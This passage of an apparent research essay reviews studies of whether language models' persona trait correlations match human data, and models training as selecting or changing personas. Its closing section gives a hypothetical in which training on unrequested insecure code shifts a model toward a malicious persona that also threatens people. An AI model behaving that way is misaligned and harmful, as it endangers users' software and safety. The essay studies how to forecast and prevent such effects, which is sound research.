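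They then compared two tables of correlations. For every pair of scales, there is one correlation among the real people and another among the simulated ones. Each pair becomes a point on a graph, with the human correlation on the horizontal axis and the model's on the vertical axis. A straight line through the points has the form

r(model) ≈ a + k × r(human).

The slope, k, shows whether the model's correlations are stronger or weaker than the human ones. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect fit. If three human correlations were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the model's were 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6, R² would be 1 because the model's correlations would follow the human pattern exactly, and k would be 1.5 because each would be 1.5 times as strong.

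For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, R² was 0.92 and the slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.4 became roughly 0.57 in the model. When Liu and colleagues left out the Big Five and used only the scales the model had filled in, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.91 and 1.41. Every model they tested had a slope above 1, including DeepSeek V3.1 at 1.38 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.62. They called this structural amplification.

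The effect did not depend on the layout of the questions. Gemini's slope was 1.41 when the researchers shuffled the Big Five answers and 1.42 when they asked for each new answer separately. The second check is useful because a model that completes a whole questionnaire at once can make its later answers agree with its earlier ones.

Similarity in meaning between items explains only part of the match. Liu and colleagues built a simple predictor based on how similar in meaning each new item was to the Big Five items. Its correlations followed the human ones much less closely, with an R² of 0.52, though its slope was 0.99.

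However, the choice of questionnaires probably made a high R² easier to reach. Most of the nine concern how well people cope with difficulty. A model that captured only that anxiety, stress and self-criticism tend to occur together, and that people with these traits tend to be less resilient and optimistic, would already get much of the pattern right. None of the nine measures honesty or willingness to harm others, the traits a developer would most want to predict.

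A model can also match the whole group well while predicting individuals only roughly. For the models for which Liu and colleagues give figures, predicted scores correlated with people's real scores at 0.37 to 0.44 on average. The models with steeper slopes made better predictions.

Amplification also occurs without a language model. When the researchers fitted an ordinary linear regression to the human data and used it to predict the same scales, the slope was about 1.55 until they added substantial random noise to the predictions. Predictions leave out whatever can't be inferred about a person from the 20 answers, so they are less noisy than the actual scores.

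### How large is the amplification?

Human answers contain random error, which makes correlations between questionnaires look weaker than they are. Liu and colleagues estimated the human correlations without this error and compared the models' correlations with those estimates. The slopes fell to around 1.0, which would mean that the models' correlations were about as strong as the true human ones.

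A second study, *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* by Hsu, Chou and Chen, had a conflicting result. It tested 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using answers from 272 people. Each model received a person's answers to one questionnaire and predicted their answers to six others. The correlations in the models' predictions followed the human pattern but were too strong, even after correction for error in the human answers.

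The disagreement need not be a contradiction, because the two studies used different participants, questionnaires and models. The models in the second study are also much smaller than Gemini or Claude. But the disagreement means there is no standard figure for scaling human correlations up or down. In one analysis, Hsu and colleagues found slopes between 0.53 and 1.53, so some models' correlations were stronger than the human ones, while others were only about half as strong.

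The individual correlations can also be far from the human ones. An appendix to *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the models had simply copied answers from the prompt. If so, they should have done better on pairs of scales from the questionnaire they had already seen. But the predicted correlation missed the human one by an average of 0.293 for those pairs and 0.284 for pairs involving a different questionnaire. This is evidence against copying, but both errors are large. A guess of zero would be closer wherever the human correlation was weaker than 0.28.

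A high R² means that the model's trait correlations fall in much the same order as those in human data. To predict how much kinder a more honest persona will be, a developer also needs the right slope for that model and a small error for that pair of traits.

### What the human data supply

When the characters are real people, some of the agreement is built into the experiment. Suppose a model predicts that neurotic people feel more stress and that extraverted people seek more support, and uses no other connection between stress and support. If researchers give the model real people's neuroticism and extraversion scores, its predictions of stress and support-seeking will be negatively correlated, because the more neurotic people in the human sample tend to be less extraverted.

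The same model could produce a different correlation with another mix of characters. Among the personas GPT-4 invented, for example, neuroticism and extraversion were almost unrelated. The experiments with real people's answers are therefore good evidence that models have learned which traits predict which others, but much weaker evidence about the correlations across the characters a model would produce by itself.

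*Beyond Persona Prompting* (Milano and Marocco, 2026), which relies even more on human data, compares two ways of giving a model a personality. The first puts a Big Five profile in the prompt, in words or as numbers. The second leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters on questionnaire answers from 15,775 people. These parameters turn five trait scores into a signal that alters the model's answers. Training used 30 items of a 50-item questionnaire, and the main test used the other 20.

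To compare the results with human data, they ran a factor analysis on each. A factor is an underlying dimension that several items share, and an item's loading describes how strongly it relates to that factor. Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how similar two factors are:

φ = Σ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² × Σ bⱼ²),

where aⱼ is the loading of item j on the factor in the human data and bⱼ is its loading in the model's data. Identical patterns give 1, even if all the model's loadings are half the size of the human ones. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more mean that the factors are effectively the same.

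A congruence value that looks high can hide substantial differences. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 on the human factor, and 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6 on the model's factor. The congruence is 0.81, even though the model's factor has lost the third item and gained the fourth, which barely loads on the human factor.

The table gives the average congruence over the five factors for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

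| Source of the answers | The 20 remaining items | A different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no personality information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Profile in the prompt, in words | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Profile in the prompt, as numbers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trained parameters, simpler version | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Trained parameters, full version | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Small network trained without a language model | 0.40 | 0.28 |

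For comparison, two random halves of the human sample agreed at 0.98 or more on both questionnaires. Prompting recovered the human factors poorly, and training recovered them much better. But the prompting figures come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models Liu and colleagues tested, so they may not generalize well to larger models.

Milano and Marocco acknowledge the circularity in their design. They created their synthetic people by drawing trait scores at random from a distribution with the same averages and covariances as the human scores, so the correlations between the five traits were in the input. The trained model largely preserved the pattern of these correlations, but their sizes differed from the human values about three times as much as the correlations in one half of the human sample differed from those in the other.

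The bottom row of the table is better evidence of what a language model contributes. The small network received the same trait scores, a numerical summary of each item's text and the same training answers, but it did badly on new items. Much of the language model's success must therefore come from knowledge it had before this training. This modestly supports the population argument, but the model was an instruct model, already post-trained to follow instructions, so the result can't show at which stage it acquired that knowledge.

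The researchers also asked the synthetic people about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, whose relations to the Big Five they had not put in. The resulting correlations resembled published human ones, with an average similarity of 0.87. They then tried a crude rule that gives desirable characteristics equal positive correlations with every Big Five trait except neuroticism, which gets a negative one. This rule scored 0.82 without using a model, so most of the apparent success required only knowing which traits people admire.

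The crude rule cannot single out one trait, so a stricter test identified the trait that best predicted each characteristic after controlling for the other four traits. Conscientiousness best predicted grit, and extraversion best predicted leadership, in all ten trained versions of the two models in the study. Both results match human research. The expected trait was the best predictor in only six versions for procrastination and five for self-esteem.

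For grit, Milano and Marocco could also compare the synthetic people with 4,029 real people who had answered the same items. Grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.56 in the real people and 0.54 in the synthetic ones, but with openness at 0.08 in the real people and 0.37 in the synthetic ones. The model reproduced the main correlation almost exactly, but it also linked grit to openness, two desirable traits that are barely related in people.

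*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026), an audit in a different field, found invented links of this kind. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their attitudes to change, engagement with work and job performance. They gave 37 language models profiles of the real respondents, with details such as gender, job role and education, and compared the models' answers with the human ones. Seven of the indirect effects they tested, in which one attitude influences another through a third, were absent from the human data, but four of those seven were significant in the models' answers.

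The audit combined six kinds of similarity, including correlations, factor structure and differences between groups, into one score. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the 100 people it was imitating scored 0.89. A statistical formula scored 0.82 without a language model, by reproducing the distributions and correlations in other respondents' answers.

A simple formula did as well as the best of 37 models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace surveys with language models. It is less discouraging for the population argument, because the formula needed other employees' answers to learn the correlations, while the language model matched it mainly by using what it already knew. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that models get the direction of the correlations found among people right but produce respondents who are too coherent and too alike. Within a single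 questionnaire, the synthetic respondents' answers varied about two thirds as much as people's did.

### Do base models have the structure too?

Under the population argument, the trait correlations come from pre-training, so base models should already have them. However, all the successful results so far come from post-trained models.

Hsu and colleagues looked for the trait correlations found among people in models' internal activity. They searched for directions in the activations that separate high scorers on a scale from low scorers, then examined whether directions for related scales lay close together. In large instruct models, the arrangement of the directions matched the relations between the scales in people, but the researchers found no such arrangement in base models.

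The internal arrangement seems to be connected to the models' answers. Models with a clearer arrangement amplified the human correlations more in their answers, with a correlation of 0.68 that hardly changed after controlling for model size. So the arrangement's absence from base models is a problem for the claim that post-training only selects from a population already there. Post-training appears to have created the arrangement, or at least organised it.

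The experiment may have been harder for base models. It gives the model a person's questionnaire answers and asks for the same person's answers to other questionnaires. Instruct models are trained to follow such requests, but a base model may not treat the numbers as describing a person whose character it should infer. It might still write a story in which an anxious character is also pessimistic. Model size also matters, because small instruct models lacked the arrangement too, and the largest base model had only 14 billion parameters.

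The close match between the persona maps of base and post-trained Gemma is some evidence on the other side. But two models can share broad dimensions, such as resemblance to the Assistant, even if one lacks the detailed trait correlations found among people. The two findings are compatible if pre-training teaches a model roughly how characters differ and post-training makes the relations between their traits clearer or easier to use.

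Post-training may also make the population of personas less diverse. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, NAACL 2025) compared simulated populations of respondents on judgements such as which colours go with which words. No model matched the diversity of people, and models given alignment training were generally less diverse than versions trained only to follow instructions. The study did not measure personality, but if the same holds for traits, the models with the clearest human-like structure may also have the least varied personas.

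The relevant model depends on which training a developer wants to predict. Someone who fine-tunes a finished assistant needs the correlations in that assistant, and it makes little difference whether pre-training or post-training produced them. To forecast the first round of post-training, a developer needs the correlations in the base model, where the evidence is weakest. Researchers could test base models better by having a large one write thousands of stories, letters and forum posts, rating two traits for each character from what the character says and does, and comparing the resulting correlations with human ones. This test would need no questionnaire, instructions or human scores in the prompt.

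## Does the model reproduce people, or descriptions of people?

A language model learns about people only from text, in which writers describe themselves, their colleagues, their enemies and characters they have made up. If writers assume that honest people are kind, a model may link honesty to kindness whether or not the two are correlated in real people. The human questionnaire data that researchers compare models with has a similar weakness, because it also consists of descriptions, usually people's descriptions of themselves. When a model's trait correlations match those in the human data, the model may have learned how people differ, or only how they describe themselves and each other.

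### Beliefs about which traits go together

Someone who hears that a new colleague is generous will probably expect her to be warm and patient too. Psychologists call a person's set of such expectations an implicit personality theory. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues mapped people's impressions of which traits belong together and found two main dimensions, from socially good to bad and from intellectually good to bad. Psychologists now usually call these warmth and competence.

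These expectations could affect personality ratings. Someone answering sixty questions about an acquaintance rarely remembers enough to answer them all, and may fill the gaps with what seems to follow from the rest. Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade called this the systematic distortion hypothesis. They compared records of behaviour made as it happened with ratings made later from memory. The correlations among the ratings matched people's judgements of which trait words are similar in meaning more closely than they matched the correlations among the recorded behaviours. Critics answered that brief records of behaviour are unreliable too, which would weaken the correlations among them.

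A related error is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences the ratings of all their traits. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character correlated too strongly and too evenly to be plausible.

A halo effect can make ratings of unrelated traits correlate. Suppose honesty and kindness are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1 across people. A rater raises both scores by the same amount for people she likes and lowers both for people she dislikes, and this adjustment has a variance of 0.5. Each rating then has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is shared, so the two ratings correlate at 0.33.

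### How much can wording predict?

Some correlations between questionnaire items follow from what the items mean. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who strongly agrees that today is Monday and so will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Less obviously, someone who likes working at a company will probably deny wanting to leave it. The paper's theory concerns the relations between items, as *Culture Blind Leadership Research* puts it, and does not predict how high anyone will score.

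To test this, Arnulf and colleagues used two algorithms that estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning. One learns from the contexts in which words appear in a large collection of text. It gives a similarity of 0.80 to "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery", which have no words in common. The researchers compared these estimates with the answers of 1,649 employees of a Norwegian financial company, who had rated their managers on a leadership questionnaire. Similarity in meaning explained 79 per cent of the variation among the 990 correlations between items. In two other workplace surveys it explained 53 and 47 per cent. The figures rose to between 68 and 87 per cent when the researchers also accounted for which scale each item belonged to.

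The algorithms treat "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as nearly the same, so the researchers used leadership theory to decide in advance which groups of items should correlate negatively.

The method failed on a personality questionnaire. Among 5,332 business students who completed 60 Big Five items, similarity in meaning explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in correlations between items. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this because designers of personality tests try to avoid items that repeat one another. But the algorithms also failed to predict that items measuring the same trait would correlate more strongly than items measuring different traits, which most people could guess from reading the questions. This suggests that the algorithms were too crude, and that the result is weak evidence that meaning plays no part in personality data.

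A newer language model did much better with single adjectives. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) used DeBERTa, a model that Microsoft trained on Wikipedia, books and web pages to fill in missing words. They gave it sentences about how a person's friends describe their personality, with one adjective supplied and two words left blank. For each of 435 adjectives, they recorded the numbers the model used to represent the blanks. They then correlated these numbers between adjectives, without using any ratings of people.

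They compared the result with several hundred people's ratings of themselves or someone they knew on the same adjectives. The first three factors had congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those in the human ratings, so only the first reached the conventional threshold for fair similarity. Neuroticism and openness appeared weakly and inconsistently. DeBERTa had some further training on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but none as an assistant. A model therefore seems able to learn at least the broad outline of human trait ratings from ordinary text, although that outline did not appear in the tests of base models described earlier.

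Cutler and Condon see no problem in a model that reflects the meanings of words instead of judgements of behaviour. According to the lexical hypothesis, on which the Big Five is based, people develop words for the differences between people that matter to them, so the structure of the vocabulary should match the structure of personality. A sceptic can instead explain the agreement between vocabulary and personality ratings by saying that people's ratings follow their vocabulary.

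Fictional characters offer an unusual test because their traits exist only in what authors write and audiences perceive. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used tens of millions of ratings of about 2,000 characters by online volunteers to calculate how 385 traits, such as joyful versus miserable, correlate across characters. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday scenarios as characters at either end of each trait. They defined the model's direction for each trait as the difference between its average activations at the two ends.

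The similarities between the model's directions correlated with the human correlations at 0.77, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms. The model's two main dimensions resembled competence and warmth. Some of the agreement may come from the prompts, which named well-known characters. For the 220 traits that allowed a comparison, the correlation was 0.78 with the names and 0.64 without them.

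Geng and colleagues say the ratings measure shared impressions of characters, not their true dispositions. So this model has learned much of the public's implicit personality theory. It may also have learned how real people differ, because the public may be largely right.

### Why psychologists believe in traits anyway

Psychologists have good reasons to think that personality ratings reflect more than beliefs about words. People who know someone in different settings, such as a sister and a workmate, tend to agree somewhat about what that person is like. A shared belief that honest people are kind can't explain this, because two people can hold that belief and still disagree about who is honest. Ratings also predict outcomes outside the questionnaire. Cutler and Condon cite research linking the broad traits to people's relationships, mental and physical health, lifespan and job performance.

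These replies show that individual traits are real, but they do not rule out errors in the correlations between traits. If the sister and the workmate both notice that Anna is honest and infer that she is kind, they will agree that she is kind without having seen her act kindly.

Researchers can remove part of the problem by correlating the sister's rating of honesty with the workmate's rating of kindness. In the halo example, the correlation of 0.33 would then fall to zero if the two raters' likes and dislikes were independent, but not if the raters shared the same implicit theory. To rule out a shared theory, researchers need records of conduct, such as whether people return extra change or help a stranger. The studies that compare models with people on personality have used questionnaires, so they cannot show whether a model's correlations match those in people's conduct.

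### Does random error explain the amplification?

Models tend to reproduce the human pattern of correlations but make it stronger, an effect called structural amplification. This effect offers a way to tell whether models reproduce people or descriptions of people. One explanation is that models leave out the random error that weakens correlations in human answers. If so, the models' stronger correlations might be closer to the true ones.

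Psychologists estimate this effect with the correction for attenuation:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(α₁ × α₂),

where α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.75 and correlate at 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40. A model with an amplification slope of 1.42 would put the same correlation at about 0.43. Compared with the observed figure, the model exaggerates by 42 per cent, but compared with the corrected one it exaggerates by only 7 per cent.

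In the study by Liu and colleagues, the average reliability was 0.75 for the human answers and 0.87 for the models' answers. The models were more consistent than people on 16 of 18 scales. Together with the slopes of around 1 after correction, this supports the view that models filter out noise.

However, that correction treats the models' answers as free of error. If a reliability of 0.87 means that they contain some error too, a model that had learned the true correlation of 0.40 would show 0.40 × 0.87, or about 0.35. The difference in reliability would then explain less than half of the rise from 0.30 to 0.43. Stereotyping would also produce high reliability, because a model that classifies someone as resilient and answers every question about resilience accordingly will be very consistent, whether or not real people are.

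Liu and colleagues also removed participants who had answered quickly, which left 309 of the 816. Correlations in this more attentive group were about 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample. This increase is in the right direction but far short of 1.42, although slow respondents can still misread questions or have a bad day.

They also added random noise to their linear regression's predictions, which lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12. This confirms that noise weakens correlations, but it can't show that a lack of noise is what strengthens them in a language model.

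The regression suggests an explanation other than error or stereotypes. Suppose resilience and optimism each depend half on calmness and half on their own set of life experiences. With perfect measurement, they correlate at 0.5. Someone who knows only how calm each person is will predict both from calmness, so the two predictions will correlate at 1. A language model that works from twenty Big Five answers is in much the same position, because its predictions leave out real variation between people that the answers don't reveal.

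The researchers' semantic baseline doesn't rule out stereotypes either. Its slope of 0.99 shows that similarity in meaning alone doesn't produce amplification, but stereotypes can also link words with different meanings. Many people expect accountants to be cautious, for example, even though "accountant" and "cautious" mean quite different things.

The models' written reasoning fits the idea that they work from general impressions. Liu and colleagues found that models usually turned the twenty answers into a short character sketch, for example of someone sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic, and used it to answer the new questions. The models relied on the right broad traits. The weights they gave to the Big Five correlated at 0.98 with those in a statistical model fitted to the human data, but for individual questions the correlation was only 0.21. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received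 only the sketch, its slope was still 1.54, compared with 1.62 when it received the answers. Models don't always report their reasoning accurately, but the slopes show, regardless of those reports, that a brief sketch of a person is enough to produce the amplification.

### When the correction fails

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* provides the strongest challenge to the noise-filtering account, because amplification remained after the correction. The result depends heavily on which scales the analysis includes. The table gives the corrected slopes for the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

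| Scales in the analysis | Pairs of scales | Average corrected slope | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.79 | 0.62–0.92 |
| 12 subscales with reliability of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.92 | 0.78–1.05 |
| 9 subscales with reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.94 | 0.80–1.05 |
| 5 subscales with reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.22–1.36 |
| 7 whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.26 | 1.19–1.39 |

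Hsu and colleagues prefer the last two rows. Their Big Five questionnaire has only two items per trait, and its agreeableness scale had a reliability of 0.30. If that scale correlates at 0.20 with another whose reliability is 0.90, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.38. Cronbach's alpha is unstable with two items and often underestimates reliability, especially when the designers chose items that cover different sides of a trait. The correction may therefore make the human correlations too strong, which would hide any amplification.

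That is a fair reason to distrust the first row, but the preferred rows also have problems. One uses ten correlations among five subscales. The other treats each questionnaire as a single scale, which combines ten items about five different personality traits into one score. With the nine subscales that meet the usual standard of 0.70, the average slope is slightly below 1. So the study doesn't establish that amplification remains after correction, and the disagreement with Liu and colleagues is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

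Filtering out noise can't explain some of the distortions, because random error shrinks a correlation towards zero but doesn't create one or reverse its sign. Hsu and colleagues found that when two subscales were uncorrelated in people, the models tended to give them a weak positive correlation, typically around 0.10. They mention a tendency to agree with statements as one possible cause. The distortion was larger in Milano and Marocco's synthetic people, whose grit and openness correlated at 0.37, compared with 0.08 in real people. Random error could have reduced a true correlation of 0.37 to 0.08 only if the two scales' reliabilities averaged around 0.2, and few researchers would publish results from scales that unreliable.

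The correction also can't remove a halo, because a halo isn't random error. In the earlier example, honesty and kindness were unrelated but their ratings correlated at 0.33. If random error lowered this to 0.25, the correction would restore it to 0.33, even though the true correlation is zero. A model whose correlations match the corrected human ones may therefore have reproduced the raters' shared bias along with the true correlations between traits.

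### Stereotypes in generated people

The evidence that models exaggerate is clearer outside personality questionnaires. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues gave models 826 sets of answers to a short personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set, including the person's gender, politics and sexual orientation. GPT-4o, not people, had produced the answers in an earlier study. The researchers then altered the answers to give every person the highest possible score on psychoticism, the psychologist Hans Eysenck's term for a mixture of toughness, impulsiveness and disregard for convention.

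| GPT-4o's invented people | Original answers | Highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 29% | 89% |
| LGBTQ+ | 30% | 94% |
| Politically progressive | 35% | 98% |

Even the original share of non-binary people is many times higher than in any national population. Amidei and colleagues don't compare these changes with the same traits in people, so their results can't be used to measure the exaggeration. But a shift from 29 to 89 per cent would require an extraordinarily strong link between personality and gender. The stereotype was also specific to the model, since GPT-3.5 made almost none of its characters non-binary under either condition, although the characters' politics changed.

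Attitudes show a similar pattern, though the method accounts for part of it. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on subjects such as guns and the climate. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict their answer to another. The correlations between statements in GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.80 with those in people's actual answers, and at 0.77 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. But GPT-4o's correlations clustered near −1 and +1, while most of the human ones were far from either extreme.

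Ma and Powell calculated GPT-4o's correlations from its predictions for imagined people who differed only in which of five possible answers they had given. If the predictions were 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 as the known answer rose from 1 to 5, the correlation would be 0.95, even though GPT-4o never predicted a strong opinion. So the clustering shows that GPT-4o's predictions are consistent, but it shows less about how strongly the model links the two attitudes.

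*Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) suggests two ways training could produce stereotypes. First, text seldom states who wrote it, and when it mentions a group, the writer is often an outsider. In a comparison with 3,200 human participants, the four models tested often described being non-binary or having impaired vision more as outsiders imagine it than as members of those groups do. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, which favours the typical member of a group over the unusual one. The models' answers varied less within every group than people's did. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

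Both mechanisms could apply to traits. Few people call themselves dishonest, so most descriptions of dishonest people come from accusers, who rarely dwell on the accused person's kindness. If a model also makes all its dishonest characters alike, it will lose the exceptions that keep the correlation between the two traits moderate in humans.

### Which human evidence would be relevant?

Each explanation of amplification suggests different evidence for forecasting the effects of training. If models filter out random error, a developer can use correlations from personality surveys after correcting them for that error. For example, if a survey found a correlation of 0.30 between honesty and kindness, and each measure had a reliability of 0.75, the developer would base the forecast on a corrected correlation of 0.40.

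If amplification comes from predicting people from too little information, the right correlations depend on how detailed the model's persona is. Correlations measured across characters known only from a few answers would be too strong for characters with long histories. The developer would need to measure them on personas about as detailed as the one in training.

If the stereotype explanation is right, popular beliefs about people could predict a model's behaviour better than accurate records of how people behave. Suppose the records show that people who swear cheat no more than anyone else, but most writers portray them as cheats. A developer then trains a model to swear. If training moves the model towards personas that swear, its other behaviour will depend on what those personas are like in the model, so it may well cheat. A forecast based on the records would wrongly predict no change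 in cheating. A poll asking the public how likely a foul-mouthed person is to cheat would give a better forecast.

In that case the population argument could survive, but developers would need a different kind of human data, namely people's beliefs about personality. These are easier to collect than records of behaviour, and the ratings of fictional characters that Geng and colleagues used are already a large collection of them. The beliefs of today's public might still differ from a model's stereotypes, because training texts include old books and specialised writing. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018), in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses*, found that business journalism best predicted how answers about leadership correlated, while general newspapers did better for motivation.

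For many pairs of traits, reputation and conduct agree, so the choice of evidence makes little difference. To separate the explanations, researchers would need pairs where reputation and conduct disagree, with good records of how people behave and a separate survey of what people expect. The story-writing test suggested earlier for base models would then show whether a model's characters follow conduct or reputation.

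## When would correlations between people predict the effects of training?

A developer who knows exactly how honesty and kindness correlate, both in people and in a model's personas, can use that knowledge to predict the effects of honesty training only if the training selects among the model's existing personas rather than changing them. A company that wants more honest staff has a similar choice. It can hire honest people, who will also tend to have the traits that correlate with honesty, or it can coach its current staff to be more honest, which may not change the rest of their character.

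### Hiring and coaching

Research on memory and intelligence shows how much correlations between people can differ from the effects of training. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013) gave 58 young adults a memory task in which they followed a stream of spoken letters and a stream of positions on a screen, and responded whenever either matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Scores on this task correlated at 0.50 with scores on a 17-problem test of reasoning about visual patterns, a standard measure of fluid intelligence. An employer who hired people one standard deviation above average on the memory task could therefore expect them to solve about one more reasoning problem than average.

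Twenty of the participants then practised the memory task for about 40 minutes a day in 20 sessions. Their average score on it rose from 1.09 to 2.60, a gain of roughly three standard deviations. The average number of reasoning problems they solved was 13.3 before the practice and 13.2 after it. If the correlation across people had applied to the effects of practice, they would have solved about three more.

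Twenty people is a small group, and an earlier study had found gains in intelligence from the same exercise. But *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies with a similar result. Memory training improved performance on the trained tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations, on other memory tasks by about 0.3, and on abilities related to intelligence by less than 0.1.

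Coaching can also change one part of a personality trait without changing the others. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 552 people who had spent three months with a smartphone coach, working on a Big Five trait of their choice. Those who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable, but no more assertive or energetic. Those who wanted to be more conscientious reported becoming more organised and productive, but no more responsible. The characteristics within each trait correlate across people, yet they did not all change together. The participants' friends and relatives noticed only small changes, none statistically significant.

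### When training selects personas

If training a model is like hiring, we can work out what it should do to other traits. Give each persona i a weight pᵢ, a level of honesty Aᵢ and a level of kindness Bᵢ. Training supplies evidence E about who is writing, and Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

p′ᵢ ∝ pᵢ × p(E | persona i).

Now assume that the evidence bears on kindness only through honesty. In other words, two personas who are equally honest are equally likely to produce the training examples, however kind they are. Their weights then rise or fall in the same proportion, so the average kindness at each level of honesty stays as it was. Assume also that this average follows a straight line, c + bA. The average kindness of the whole population is then c + b × (average honesty), both before and after training. Subtracting one from the other gives

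change in average B = b × change in average A, where b = Cov(A, B) / Var(A).

The number b is the between-persona slope. When we measure both traits in standard deviations, it equals the correlation.

Let the invented town described earlier be a population of 100 personas: 40 are honest and kind, 40 are neither, 10 are honest but unkind, and 10 are kind but dishonest. The slope is 0.6, because 80 per cent of the honest personas are kind, compared with 20 per cent of the dishonest ones. If training multiplies the weight of every honest persona by nine relative to the dishonest ones, the honest share rises from 50 to 90 per cent and the kind share rises from 50 to 74 per cent. The 24-point increase in kindness is 0.6 times the 40-point increase in honesty.

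This training lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.41, because nearly everyone is now honest, but the slope is still 0.6. A developer should therefore forecast from slopes, and should not expect the correlation to be the same after training as before.

Statisticians who study admissions and recruitment call this problem range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which choose students solely by an entrance examination. This is direct selection, which matches the derivation above. In indirect selection, the school uses something else related to the examination score, to later success or to both.

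Training examples can easily select indirectly. Suppose a developer teaches honesty with blunt criticism, which dishonest personas never write and which honest but unkind personas are four times as likely to write as honest and kind ones. The whole town then becomes honest. The kind and unkind personas that remain have weights of 40 × 1 and 10 × 4, so half the population is kind, the same as before training. The slope of 0.6 would have predicted a rise to 80 per cent. That prediction fails, even though the survey described the population accurately, because the examples carried evidence about kindness as well as honesty.

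### When training changes the personas

Training might instead work like coaching, making each persona more honest without changing its weight. Predicting the result would then require the within-persona slope rather than the between-persona slope, and even that applies only if training changes honesty in the same way that ordinary circumstances do.

Suppose training raises honesty by two standard deviations, and the slope of kindness on honesty is 0.3 between personas and −0.2 within a persona. All quantities are in the population's standard deviations. Kindness then rises by 0.6 (2 × 0.3) if training selects among personas, but falls by 0.4 (2 × 0.2) if training changes the personas themselves.

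Real training may do some of each. Evolutionary biologists have an exact formula for separating the two, named after George Price. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it for any measurable property of a population. For kindness it becomes

change in average B = Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ) × Bᵢ + Σ p′ᵢ × (change in Bᵢ).

The first sum is the effect of reweighting the personas without changing them. The second is the effect of changing the personas, calculated with their new weights. The table applies this decomposition to the same two-standard-deviation rise in honesty, assuming every persona changes by the same amount.

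| Share of the honesty gain due to selection | Effect of selection on kindness | Effect of change on kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| 75% | +0.45 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| 50% | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 40% | +0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

A developer who knew both slopes perfectly, but not how much of the change was due to selection, could not predict even whether kindness would go up or down. The Price equation can't provide that share in advance, because it only divides a change that someone has already measured. Critics have called it a mathematical tautology, and Frank agrees that it is only another way of writing the total change. To make a forecast, the developer would need some independent reason to think that training works mostly by selection.

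### Training examples as evidence

The persona selection hypothesis offers such a reason, by treating each training example as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a model has two personas. A careful programmer has 98 per cent of the weight and writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, while a malicious programmer has the other 2 per cent and writes it half the time. A developer then trains the model on one example of insecure code that nobody asked for.

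The careful persona's new weight is proportional to 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, and the malicious persona's to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0100. After one example, the malicious persona has about 50 per cent of the weight. A second example multiplies its odds by 50 again, which raises its share to about 98 per cent. If the malicious persona also threatens people and the careful one doesn't, threats become far more common even though no training example contained one.

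Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security. Both personas would be equally likely to write it, so the same code would no longer be evidence of malice. Each such example multiplies both weights by the same number, and the malicious persona stays at 2 per cent however many the developer adds. A training method called inoculation prompting uses this idea.

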